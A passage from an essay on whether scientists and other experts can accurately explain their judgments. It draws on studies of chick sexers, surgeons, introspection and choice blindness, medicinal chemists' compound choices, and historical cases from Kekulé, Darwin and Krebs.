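| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5 | 84 |
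| Novices without instructions | 59.0 | 54.1 |
| Five professional sexers | 72 | – |

The instructions also changed which photographs the novices got wrong. The correlation between their scores on each photograph and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the professionals were using much the same difference in shape. It isn't proof, because the professionals also said they matched chicks to many remembered types, which sounds closer to Dreyfus's view of expertise.

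The novices had not gained the full skill of professionals in a minute. Most of the photographs showed rare or difficult types, and a professional can press on a live chick to see the bump more clearly. At their best, professionals are right more than 99% of the time at work. But they took over two months on average to reach 95%, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. An important part of their skill was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state if someone made the effort. In this case, the effort came from psychologists who had a theory about which differences in shape people see most easily.

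Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and collected a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

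In cognitive task analysis, interviewers may begin by watching an expert work. They then ask about each stage of the task, including what she noticed, what she decided and why, and what might have gone wrong. They often combine the answers of several experts. Researchers have often studied surgeons, who must teach procedures they now perform almost automatically.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons to explain how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure without help left out nearly 70% of the decisions it requires. Only one surgeon was given a structured interview. It produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but some of the difference may be due to that surgeon.

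*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the front of the neck. While teaching, they left out 73% of the decisions and 51% of the actions, and explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% when the interviewer probed further.

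Both results show that an expert can unintentionally leave most of her decisions out of her first explanation. Prompting brings back some of what is missing, but in the later study a third of the steps were still absent. The true share may be higher, because the researchers built their list of necessary steps from interviews with other surgeons, which would miss any step that no surgeon could put into words.

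These recovered accounts seem to help some learners. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 mostly small studies. Surgical trainees whose lessons came from such interviews performed about two standard deviations better than trainees with conventional lessons, a very large difference. The two studies that compared medical students' technical performance found no clear benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some knowledge of surgery before they can use the experts' decisions. Similarly, an explanation from the laboratory head might help a doctoral student but not a first-year undergraduate.

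Choosing a research problem lacks the agreed goal and fairly fixed sequence of steps that surgery has. David Feldon's work on how researchers design experiments is a closer comparison. In *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, Feldon (2007) identified three strategies among participants who ranged from experts to non-experts. Some began with a strong prediction from a theory, some with a complicated exploratory design that might reveal a pattern, and others with the simplest designs possible. When describing their work, the participants left out at least 48% of the steps they took to design their studies and evaluate the results.

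Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, compared researchers' explanations with what they did while designing a simulated experiment, and judged the explanations largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common when the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation. Inaccurate explanations are a more serious problem than incomplete ones, because an interviewer may be able to fill in missing steps, but asking for more detail about steps the researcher never took may produce more false statements. Choosing a problem probably involves more abstract thinking than most tasks, so Feldon's result counts against the claim that scientists can easily explain their taste.

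An interviewer could still question the head the way the nurses were questioned. She would ask about the last three ideas the head rejected, when the doubts began and what would have removed them, rather than what makes a good project. The head might recall that two other groups had given up on expert reviewers because the experts were too slow. These answers would be difficult to check because nobody will run the rejected projects, whereas blood tests eventually showed whether the nurses' cues were right.

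### Learning taste as training a network

Machine learning researchers sometimes describe building research taste as training a neural network. A newcomer's judgment starts out poor, like an untrained network's, and improves as they see more examples of research and how it turned out. A mentor can provide these examples much faster than the newcomer's own projects, especially if the newcomer guesses what the mentor will say before asking.

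The comparison suggests that scientists learn in both the ways that engineers train models. The student imitates the mentor's verdicts and also learns from the outcomes of their own projects. The head presumably did the same when she was young. A model trained to copy her picks would therefore indirectly learn some of what outcomes taught her, but it would not receive the reasons her mentors gave her.

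Human and AI taste are most alike when both are learned from cases with feedback. Both the head and a model can end up making judgments without being able to give the grounds for them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to both, since training can't reveal cues that don't exist. But Kahneman and Klein say that where prediction is difficult, algorithms often beat people because they are better at finding weak cues and apply them consistently. In the studies they discuss, clinicians had not missed any strong cue that the algorithm used. If the same is true of research, a model trained on outcomes that chose better projects than the head might do so by using many weak cues, which would be hard to turn into a short reason.

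The parallel is weaker in the number of cases, since the head's 48 verdicts are about a hundredth of the 4,479 examples that Gong, Li and Zhou used for management research alone. She could hardly have learned her taste from so few outcomes without other help.

Some of that help was teaching. One minute of instruction, with only four labelled examples, improved the novices' accuracy at sexing chicks by more than 20 percentage points. A model fine-tuned only on an expert's choices doesn't get this kind of help. Language models can also follow written instructions, but the criteria that Gong and colleagues gave them raised their scores only a little above chance. It is unclear whether the models misapplied good criteria or the criteria left out something important.

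The head also understood relevant concepts before she saw any cases. She knows how papers cite one another, so she can work out that following citations will find papers that a keyword search misses, even if she has never seen a project like this one. An untrained network has no such knowledge, but a language model has some, because it learns from a vast amount of text before anyone fine-tunes it on research choices. Describing it as a blank network is therefore almost as inaccurate as describing her that way.

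A lab head can put into words the reasons she learned from concepts and teaching, but what she absorbed from cases may come to her only as a feeling that a project is promising. She may not be able to tell the two apart. Even steps she learned from a teacher can become automatic with practice, and she may then leave them out when her own student asks how she decides.

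## How accurately people report what drove their choices

Besides leaving things out of their explanations, people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with what they chose. Psychologists can check for such errors when they control what influences a choice, or when they have recorded enough choices to infer what influenced them. They have found that people explain some of their decisions almost perfectly and others no better than a stranger could.

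### Reasons that a stranger could have given

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several experiments in which people failed to recognize what had influenced them. In one, researchers laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected them, nearly everyone said no.

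In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a task in which they had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of the brand Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when the researchers asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

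Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, using their culture's shared ideas about why people do things. For example, sheerness seems a better reason to prefer a pair of stockings than its position on the right. On this view, an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Otherwise it is a confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that does not match its causes.

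If people work out their reasons in this way, a stranger who knows the situation should do equally well. Nisbett and a colleague tested this by having students read a file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files differed in five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from a brief summary of the details. The researchers correlated both sets of answers with the true effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

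| Quality rated | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people have sound ideas about what should count, and observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

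The laboratory head told her student that the citation tools were closest to how scientists really read. Anyone who builds software for scientists could have predicted this answer. It may be true, but its plausibility is poor evidence for it, because she would probably have found a plausible answer whether or not it was true.

The counsellor experiment was a hard test, however, because each student read only one version of the file and could not compare their rating with the one they would have given without the coffee spill. The researchers knew only the average effect across many readers. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. They also accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that something else may have mattered more to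 them than the detail under study.

They also discuss an older experiment that is closer to research, because participants had to come up with an idea. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Most said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had shown some participants a useless hint before he moved the cord, and all of them credited the useless hint. A scientist could forget the seminar remark that led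 to her best project and sincerely credit a paper she had read that week.

### Asking at the right time, about the right thing

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that such errors come largely from how researchers ask. Their theory is that people can report what they are paying attention to during a task, and can remember some of it shortly afterwards. People have to infer an answer when asked about something they never paid attention to. They also have to infer one when an experimenter asks, "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of problems. By then they have forgotten most of the details, and they may have done the later problems automatically.

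Ericsson and Simon therefore prefer to have people think aloud as they work. They also suggest a way to judge later reports. Someone who says she solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals may be guessing, but if she immediately names the goals, and they fit the other evidence about how she solved it, she probably remembers them. By this standard, the student learns very little from "I look for depth." "I turned down the expert reviewers because each search would have taken a week" is better evidence, especially if the delay appears in the head's notes from the meeting.

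The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson say their experiments don't rule out accurate reports of mental processes, for instance if researchers interrupted people midway or told them in advance to pay attention. A lab head rarely works under those conditions, because her student usually asks for her reasons after she has decided.

Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair that seems at least as good as the best so far. If the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. Position affects the result, but she compares quality at every step, so "quality" is a correct report of the rule she followed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection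 should be about in the stocking case.

This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty, but knowing only that she went by quality would not help anyone predict which of four identical pairs she would take. They could make a fair guess if they knew how the pairs were arranged. Similarly, if the head reads several research proposals that are about equally good, the order in which she reads them may determine which one she chooses, even though she thinks only about their merits.

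### Explaining a choice one never made

In the first experiment on choice blindness, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but three times they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% were still undetected by the end of the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the face they had rejected had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one.

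Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the words people used to explain real and swapped choices, and found very few differences. So a listener could hardly tell from the wording whether a reason could have driven the choice. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have since found the same effect with consumer products, moral judgments and people's reports of their own symptoms. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports changes in pupil size and behaviour suggesting that people detect some swaps without mentioning them.

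These experiments show that people can invent a reason for a choice, but not that they usually do. Someone who explains a real choice may be remembering what attracted her, even if she would have invented a reason after a swap. Most of the choices in the experiments were also quick and unimportant. The head would certainly notice if her student started building the wrong project, but if she scored forty proposals in one afternoon and a clerk entered one score wrongly, she might not notice the error when a colleague asked her a month later to defend that score.

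Asking for reasons can also change the judgment. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained tasters. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their opinions to fit. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, because it predicts that talking will change people's thinking if it makes them consider things they would otherwise have ignored. A lab head who must write down her reasons before choosing may therefore choose differently from one who explains her choice afterwards. The first head's reasons might be more accurate, because she acted on them, even if her choices were worse.

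### How to measure the accuracy of a self-report

The experiments so far mostly test whether people notice a single influence that the researchers have arranged. To find out how well someone understands her choices as a whole, researchers take these steps:

1. Record many of her choices between options that differ on several attributes.
2. Estimate the fitted weights from these choices.
3. Ask her how much weight she thinks she gave each attribute.
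4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of weights.

Suppose the laboratory head has made a hundred choices between pairs of proposals, and the results look like this:

| Criterion | Fitted weight | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a clear result | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Closeness to how scientists work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Importance of the problem | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost | 0 | 0.1 |
| Novelty | 0 | 0.1 |

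The correlation depends on how far each weight is from its column's average, which is 0.2 for both columns. Multiplying the two differences in each row and adding up the products gives 0.09. Squaring the differences in each column and adding up the squares gives 0.26 for the fitted weights and 0.04 for the reported ones. The correlation is 0.09/√(0.26 × 0.04), or about 0.88.

This score is high for someone who names five criteria and uses three, because the correlation depends on the pattern of the weights. She gives larger weights to the criteria that matter more, and spreading her weights too evenly lowers her score only a little.

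Her account could still mislead the student. Suppose two proposals are equal on cost and novelty. The first scores one point higher on how quickly it would give a result, and the second scores one point higher on both importance and closeness to how scientists work. The weights she reports favor the second by 0.5 to 0.3, but the fitted weights favor the first by 0.6 to 0.4, so she would probably choose the first. A good correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that someone else can use her account to predict her choices.

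### Ordinary people choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this method to study everyday choices. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two options, which were described in a table by nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other, the options were real films, rated on attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

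Some people decide by a shortcut, such as looking only at the most important attribute, instead of weighing everything. Morris and colleagues allowed for several shortcuts when they estimated how much weight people gave each attribute, and found that only 40% of people had weighed everything. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how self-aware people were.

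The average correlations between reported and fitted weights were as follows.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three highest-weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Someone who chooses a home by size alone can get a perfect score just by saying so, and about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute. Excluding these people lowers the scores only slightly. People can also score well by knowing which attributes they ignored, which the last row of the table accounts for. They were still fairly accurate about the attributes that mattered most to them, though less so for films.

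Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. A lab head might similarly know that she values speed and importance, but not realise that she ignores importance whenever a project would take more than a year.

Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with strangers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer the weights behind them, with a bonus for accuracy. The participants got no bonus but still did better. The observers' correlations averaged 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, which puts them at roughly 0.63 and 0.32.

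So the participants seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal to an attentive stranger. Morris and colleagues think this was probably direct awareness of how they chose, but acknowledge that participants might also have inferred it from other memories. For example, a participant might remember hating a small flat she once lived in, and infer that size must have mattered to her. The researchers doubt that such inferences explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films described their choices no more accurately. If the head can report her weights better than the student can infer them, he should ask her, however she comes to know them.

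People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues found no trait that predicted it. People who described themselves as reflective and insightful were no more accurate than others. So a lab head who feels sure of her reasons won't necessarily report them more accurately than one who hesitates.

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 people who study decision making, most of them academics, and asked them to forecast the average correlation. The mean forecast was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with a mean forecast of 0.32. Specialists seem to have taken Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-reports too far, at least for simple choices between options in a table.

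### Chemists choosing what to develop

Medicinal chemists decide which compounds a drug company should develop, which is closer to choosing a research project than choosing a home from a table is. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists at the drug company Novartis to look through about 4,000 fragments, which are small molecules that chemists can build up into drugs, in eight batches over two months. For each fragment, the chemists decided whether they would be willing to follow it up if it showed promise in a test. They all had doctoral-level training, and the share of fragments they accepted ranged from 7% to 97%.

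The researchers then trained two kinds of computer program to predict each chemist's decisions from the properties of the fragments, grouped into 14 types such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings of atoms. One kind started with the type of property that best predicted a chemist's choices, and added another only if it improved the predictions by a set amount. It needed an average of 2.1 types per chemist, and the other kind needed 1.6. In a questionnaire after the last batch, the chemists reported using an average of 8.1.

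Kutchukian and colleagues also checked, for each type of property, whether the chemists who said they used it were the ones whose choices depended on it. They found no statistical relation for either program. The two programs' results did tend to agree, with the same property ranked most important for 12 of the 19 chemists. One chemist preferred larger fragments, and size was the best predictor of that chemist's choices, but the chemist didn't list it. By default, the screen had shown the size of every molecule, measured by its number of non-hydrogen atoms.

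At least one chemist did much better. Before starting, this chemist wrote down a list of features to look for, mostly involving rings, and referred to it throughout. The choices followed the features on the list, although the chemist also reported several other properties that the programs did not find. Ericsson and Simon would expect such a report to be accurate, because the chemist was attending to the list while choosing. Having the list may also have led the chemist to choose more consistently with it.

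Some of the gap between eight properties and two may come from the method. The researchers had already removed fragments with undesirable chemical groups, poor solubility or extreme values of certain properties. A chemist who always rejects reactive compounds could truthfully say so, but the programs could not detect this if hardly any reactive compounds were left. When the researchers tested their method on simulated chemists with known rules, it could recover up to four types of property. But the simulated chemists broke their rules only 5% of the time. Real chemists are probably much less consistent, which makes small influences harder to find. With only 19 chemists, a statistical test might also miss a moderate relation between what they said and what they did.

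The chemists may also have been describing their goals, while the programs identified the cues they used. If a chemist wants fragments that are easy to make and judges this by their rings, she might write "easy to make" on the questionnaire, while a program that predicts her choices picks out ring structure. Both descriptions would be right. The laboratory head may likewise want projects that are "close to how scientists really read" and judge this by whether a proposal mentions citations.

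Counting the types of property understates how much the chemists took into account, because even a program that uses one type can contain a complicated rule. One chemist's choices depended on which chemical groups a fragment contained. This chemist generally disliked a certain kind of ring but accepted it if the fragment also contained a carboxylic acid, perhaps because the acid gives chemists a convenient place to attach other parts.

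None of this explains why the chemist who favoured larger fragments didn't mention size, unless the chemist was choosing by another property that larger fragments tend to have. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that the chemists may have justified their decisions afterwards and listed as many properties as they thought an expert should consider, which is much what Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

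### Experts who disagree with themselves

A self-report can only be as accurate as the choices are consistent. If a scientist would choose differently on another day, no set of weights will fit all her decisions. To check for this, Kutchukian and colleagues hid 227 repeated fragments in the batches the chemists reviewed. On a scale where 1 means identical decisions, the chemists' two sets of answers had a low average similarity of 0.52, and the similarity between different chemists was even lower, at 0.28.

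Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004), in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, ran a similar check at the drug company Pharmacia. They secretly added the same 250 compounds, all of which a senior chemist had already rejected, to each of 11 lists of about 2,000. Thirteen chemists, most of whom reviewed two lists, removed any compounds they found undesirable. The chemists were not very consistent in which of the 250 they rejected.

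Chemists are more consistent when they compare compounds in pairs. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) asked chemists in early rounds of a later Novartis project which of two molecules they preferred, and showed them some pairs twice. Individual chemists repeated their choice between about 79% and 100% of the time. Choosing between two compounds requires no fixed standard, whereas someone who accepts or rejects compounds one by one has to apply the same standard across hundreds of decisions.

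These figures limit how accurately any explanation could predict a chemist's choices. Suppose she follows a rule on each pair with probability q and otherwise makes the opposite choice. If she sees the same pair twice, she will choose the same way with probability q² + (1 − q)². If she does so 79% of the time, q is about 0.88, so even a perfect statement of her rule would get about 12% of her choices wrong. Anyone testing an account of the laboratory head's taste should therefore ask her to judge some pairs twice, so that her inconsistency isn't counted as an error in the account.

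### Why the chemists did worse

Morris and colleagues' participants had an easier task than a chemist explaining her judgment of a molecule. The table named each attribute and gave its value, so they could think "this one is bigger" in words as they chose. Later they only had to rate attributes from the same list. A chemist sees a drawing with no such list and may respond to the whole pattern, as a chess master does to a position. To explain herself, she must work out which features she responded to and then name them. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of attributes that nobody has spelled out for them.

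The chemists also had far more attributes to choose from. Someone renting a home can notice all nine and decide which matter, but a fragment has dozens of properties, many of which go together. Larger molecules tend to have more rings and more chemical groups, so a chemist could easily credit one property with the effect of another. Experience may also make people's reports less accurate. In a study of stockbrokers by Paul Slovic and two colleagues, those who had been in the business longest tended to be the least accurate in describing how they weighed information about companies. Kutchukian and colleagues expect novice chemists to describe their choices better than experts, provided they have time to think. This is consistent with the surgeons leaving out most of the decisions in procedures they knew well.

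Part of the difference comes from how researchers asked the question and scored the answers. The chemists said which properties they had used, and the researchers compared these with the ones the programs needed. By that standard, the head in the worked example would seem rather unaware of her own reasons, because she names two criteria she doesn't use, yet she scores 0.88 by correlation for the same answers. The chemists might have scored better if they had rated how much each property mattered, because they could have given most of their eight properties a low weight. They also answered after weeks of intermittent work, whereas the people choosing homes had just finished and had known to pay attention to how they chose.

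People may recognise their own weights when they can't state them. In *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty had students rate possible roommates, fitted weights to their ratings, and then showed them sets of weights belonging to several people. Many could pick out their own, although earlier research had generally found that people stated their weights poorly. The chick sexer Heimer Carlson had likewise recognised the psychologists' sketch. A student could try this with the head by writing several descriptions of her taste, only one of which fits her record, and asking her which is right. He would need the false descriptions because people who accept a swapped photograph as their own choice might also accept a flattering account of their taste.

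Nobody can tell from these studies how much of the gap is due to expertise, because the ordinary people and the chemists did such different tasks. A direct test would give chemists a table of nine named properties for each of a hundred pairs of molecules, then ask how much weight they gave each property. If they reported their weights as accurately as the people choosing homes, their trouble with fragments would be mainly in noticing and naming what they see. If they were still inaccurate, years of practice might have made their choices too automatic to report.

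Research proposals are more like the fragments than the homes, because they come without a table of attributes and much of what makes one attractive has no agreed name. Feldon's psychology researchers, who described their own experimental designs largely inaccurately, also had to decide for themselves what to mention. But someone can turn proposals into a table, as Fan, Wang and colleagues did with their six criteria. The head could probably report quite accurately how much weight she gives each criterion, even if she couldn't say what makes one proposal seem deeper than another.

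## Scientists' accounts of their discoveries, compared with notebooks and recordings

The chemists at Novartis explained their choices within weeks of making them, but the best-known explanations in science come years later, in speeches, memoirs and interviews by scientists who have become famous. Historians can check some of these stories against letters and laboratory notebooks, and at least one psychologist has recorded scientists at work. A story can be wrong about why a scientist took up a problem or about how she reached the answer. Only the first error bears directly on strategic taste, but the second may also misdescribe many smaller choices about which experiment to run next.

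### Finding an idea and defending it

The usual terms for this difference come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how someone actually came to an idea, and the context of justification is the argument for accepting it. A mathematician may find a theorem by doodling triangles, then publish a proof without mentioning them. Reichenbach left the study of discovery to psychologists. Karl Popper thought that inventing a theory neither needs logical analysis nor is "susceptible to it" (quoted in Downes, *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*).

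The laboratory head's answer to her student could belong to either context. "This plan is closest to how scientists really read" is an argument for the citation tools, and it would be just as good if she had picked them because she liked the person who proposed them. A sound justification is therefore not enough to make her choice explicable.

Choosing a problem doesn't fit neatly into either of Reichenbach's contexts, because the scientist must commit her time before she has a result to justify. The philosopher Larry Laudan later added a context of pursuit, in which scientists decide which ideas are worth working on before anyone has grounds to accept them. Scientists can write down their reasons for pursuing an idea before they start, such as "the experiment is cheap and nobody else has the equipment". That makes these reasons easier to check than a scientist's memory of how an idea came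 to her.

In his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, though he did not accuse his colleagues of misreporting facts. The standard paper puts the results before the discussion, as if scientists had gathered facts with no expectations and only then wondered what they meant. Medawar held that scientists start with an expectation, which determines what they think is worth observing, and he wanted the discussion to come first. If he was right, a student who learns only from papers will see many good experiments but seldom find out why anyone chose to run them.

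### Kekulé's snake

In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in benzene are joined in a ring. In 1890, at a celebration in Berlin, he described publicly for the first time how he had thought of it. He said he had been working on his textbook one night in Ghent when he turned his chair to the fire and dozed. He saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes until one of them seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. In *It Began with a Daydream*, the historian Alan Rocke dates the dream, if it happened as Kekulé described it, to early 1862, 28 years before the speech.

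Historians disagree about whether to believe Kekulé's story of the dream. One scholar called him a fraud who invented it to claim priority over rivals, including Archibald Couper and Joseph Loschmidt. Rocke replies that nobody was disputing Kekulé's priority in 1890. Kekulé also spoke seriously and warned his audience that a scientist must do much more than dream. According to the Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé*, most historians see no reason to doubt the story. But Rocke accepts that nobody can confirm it, because no document records the dream and a sincere man's memory can be wrong.

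Kekulé's story, even if true, leaves out earlier proposals by other chemists. Couper had proposed rings for two compounds other than benzene in 1858, and Auguste Laurent had published a hexagonal symbol for a relative of benzene in 1854. Neither man was describing the structure Kekulé proposed, but Kekulé knew their papers, and Rocke allows that earlier work may have influenced him without his realising it. The people in Maier's experiment likewise forgot the moving cord that had helped them.

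Chemists could draw more than 200 structures with benzene's formula, C₆H₆, so the hard part was finding evidence for one of them, not thinking of a ring. In 1862 chemists thought they had found two forms of benzene, which seemed to count against a symmetrical ring. Research in 1863 and 1864 corrected this mistake. Evidence also began to suggest that replacing two of benzene's hydrogen atoms always gave three different compounds. A ring explains why. If the six corners are alike and the first replacement is at corner 1, the second can be at corner 2, 3 or 4, because corners 5 and 6 only give mirror images of 3 and 2. The dream, if it happened, may explain where Kekulé got the idea of a ring, but these results gave him reason to believe it.

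Kekulé's speech may have been wrong about how he reached the answer, but his reasons for working on benzene are much less mysterious. His textbook had reached the point where he had to cover such compounds, and Rocke thinks their growing importance to the dye industry also mattered. In August 1864 two other chemists published a paper on the subject, and he began to act because he feared they would get there first. In January 1865 he wrote to his friend Adolf Baeyer that he would soon send off a theory in which "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good". By April he was telling Baeyer that the theory was an inexhaustible treasure trove, which would supply plenty of dissertation topics. A student could easily understand that reason and apply it to other problems.

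### Darwin's missing theory

Charles Darwin's recollections, written in 1876, contain an error that is easier to prove. In *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography*, he says that he opened his first notebook on the origin of species in July 1837 and worked "on true Baconian principles, and without any theory". He meant Francis Bacon's method of gathering facts before explaining them. He says he finally had a theory to work with when he happened to read Thomas Malthus on population in the autumn of 1838.

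Darwin's notebooks survive, and de Beer's edition (1969), in *Bulletin of the British Museum (Natural History)*, dates the first to between July 1837 and February 1838. Darwin was theorising in it from the start. The psychologist Howard Gruber, who studied the notebooks for *Darwin on Man* (1974), found an early idea that Darwin soon gave up: life begins as simple particles with a limited lifespan, which would explain why species die out. Later in the same notebook, still months before he read Malthus, Darwin wrote that "my theory would give zest to recent & fossil Comparative Anatomy". *Charles Darwin*, a biography edited by his son Francis, reproduces the page. On it Darwin lists the research he expects his theory to encourage, including work on instinct, heredity and hybrids, and hopes that this will lead to laws of change.

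When Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he had collected facts "without any theory", he may have meant without natural selection, which he had not yet thought of. But he says in the same passage that he was collecting facts that bore on variation in animals and plants, and he could not have known which facts those were without some idea of what he was looking for. He may have described himself as a patient collector because that was a respectable way to do science. If so, Medawar's complaint that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking behind a discovery would also apply to Darwin's memoir.

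Darwin's notebook better supports his account of why he chose the problem. He recalls being struck by how well animals are adapted to their lives, as a woodpecker is to climbing trees. Until someone could explain such adaptations, he thought it almost useless to gather indirect evidence that species had changed. This is a judgment about which question to answer first, and the notebook page fits it, because "causes of change" is among the subjects he wanted to examine. But he wrote the memoir after natural selection had made him famous for explaining adaptation, so he may have exaggerated how much adaptation figured in his early thinking.

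### Krebs and his two cycles

The biochemist Hans Krebs left one of the fullest records of any discoverer. In 1932 he and his assistant, Kurt Henseleit, worked out how the liver turns ammonia, which is poisonous, into urea. In the version that soon became standard, there are three reactions:

1. Ornithine, ammonia and carbon dioxide form citrulline and water.
2. Citrulline and more ammonia form arginine and water.
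3. Arginine and water form urea and ornithine.

The last reaction regenerates the ornithine used in the first, so a small amount of ornithine can help make a large amount of urea.

The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed Krebs's research from Krebs's notebooks and interviewed him about it. *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus* (Holmes, 1998) reports that Krebs needed nine months to get from routine tests of older theories to the urea cycle. He began with little more than a method and a belief that it would be useful for studying metabolism. In Otto Warburg's laboratory he had learned to measure chemical reactions quickly and precisely in thin slices of living tissue. He lacked the training in organic chemistry to work out likely reactions on paper, so he took candidate reactions from other people's publications and tested them.

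Other scientists can understand and copy this reason for choosing a problem, and Herbert Simon turned it into general advice. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he says that a problem is good if someone would care about the answer and you have some idea of the first steps towards it. To solve it before anyone else, you also need what he calls a secret weapon, such as a technique your competitors lack. For Krebs, this was Warburg's tissue-slice technique. Simon's advice would have ruled out many bad projects for the laboratory head, but two of her three proposals might well pass.

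Krebs's memory and his notebooks differ more over his second major discovery, the citric acid cycle of 1937, through which cells get energy from food. He later called it the result of a very slow process of evolution that began in 1932. Holmes found that the work did stretch over years but was not continuous. Krebs switched between several lines of research with different aims. He hit what he called a wall in December 1933 and did not return to the problem until 1936.

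He then followed a different idea, a linear series of reactions in which one molecule gains oxygen and another loses it. By July 1936 he was confident enough to publish it in *Nature*. Over the following months his data turned out to allow more than one interpretation, and he gradually retreated from the idea. In April 1937 he came across a short article by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop on how animal tissue breaks down citric acid. He had already found that tissue makes citric acid, but had dismissed this as a side reaction. Together, the two processes formed a closed loop. Within about six weeks he and a research assistant, William Johnson, had done the main experiments and he had written his paper.

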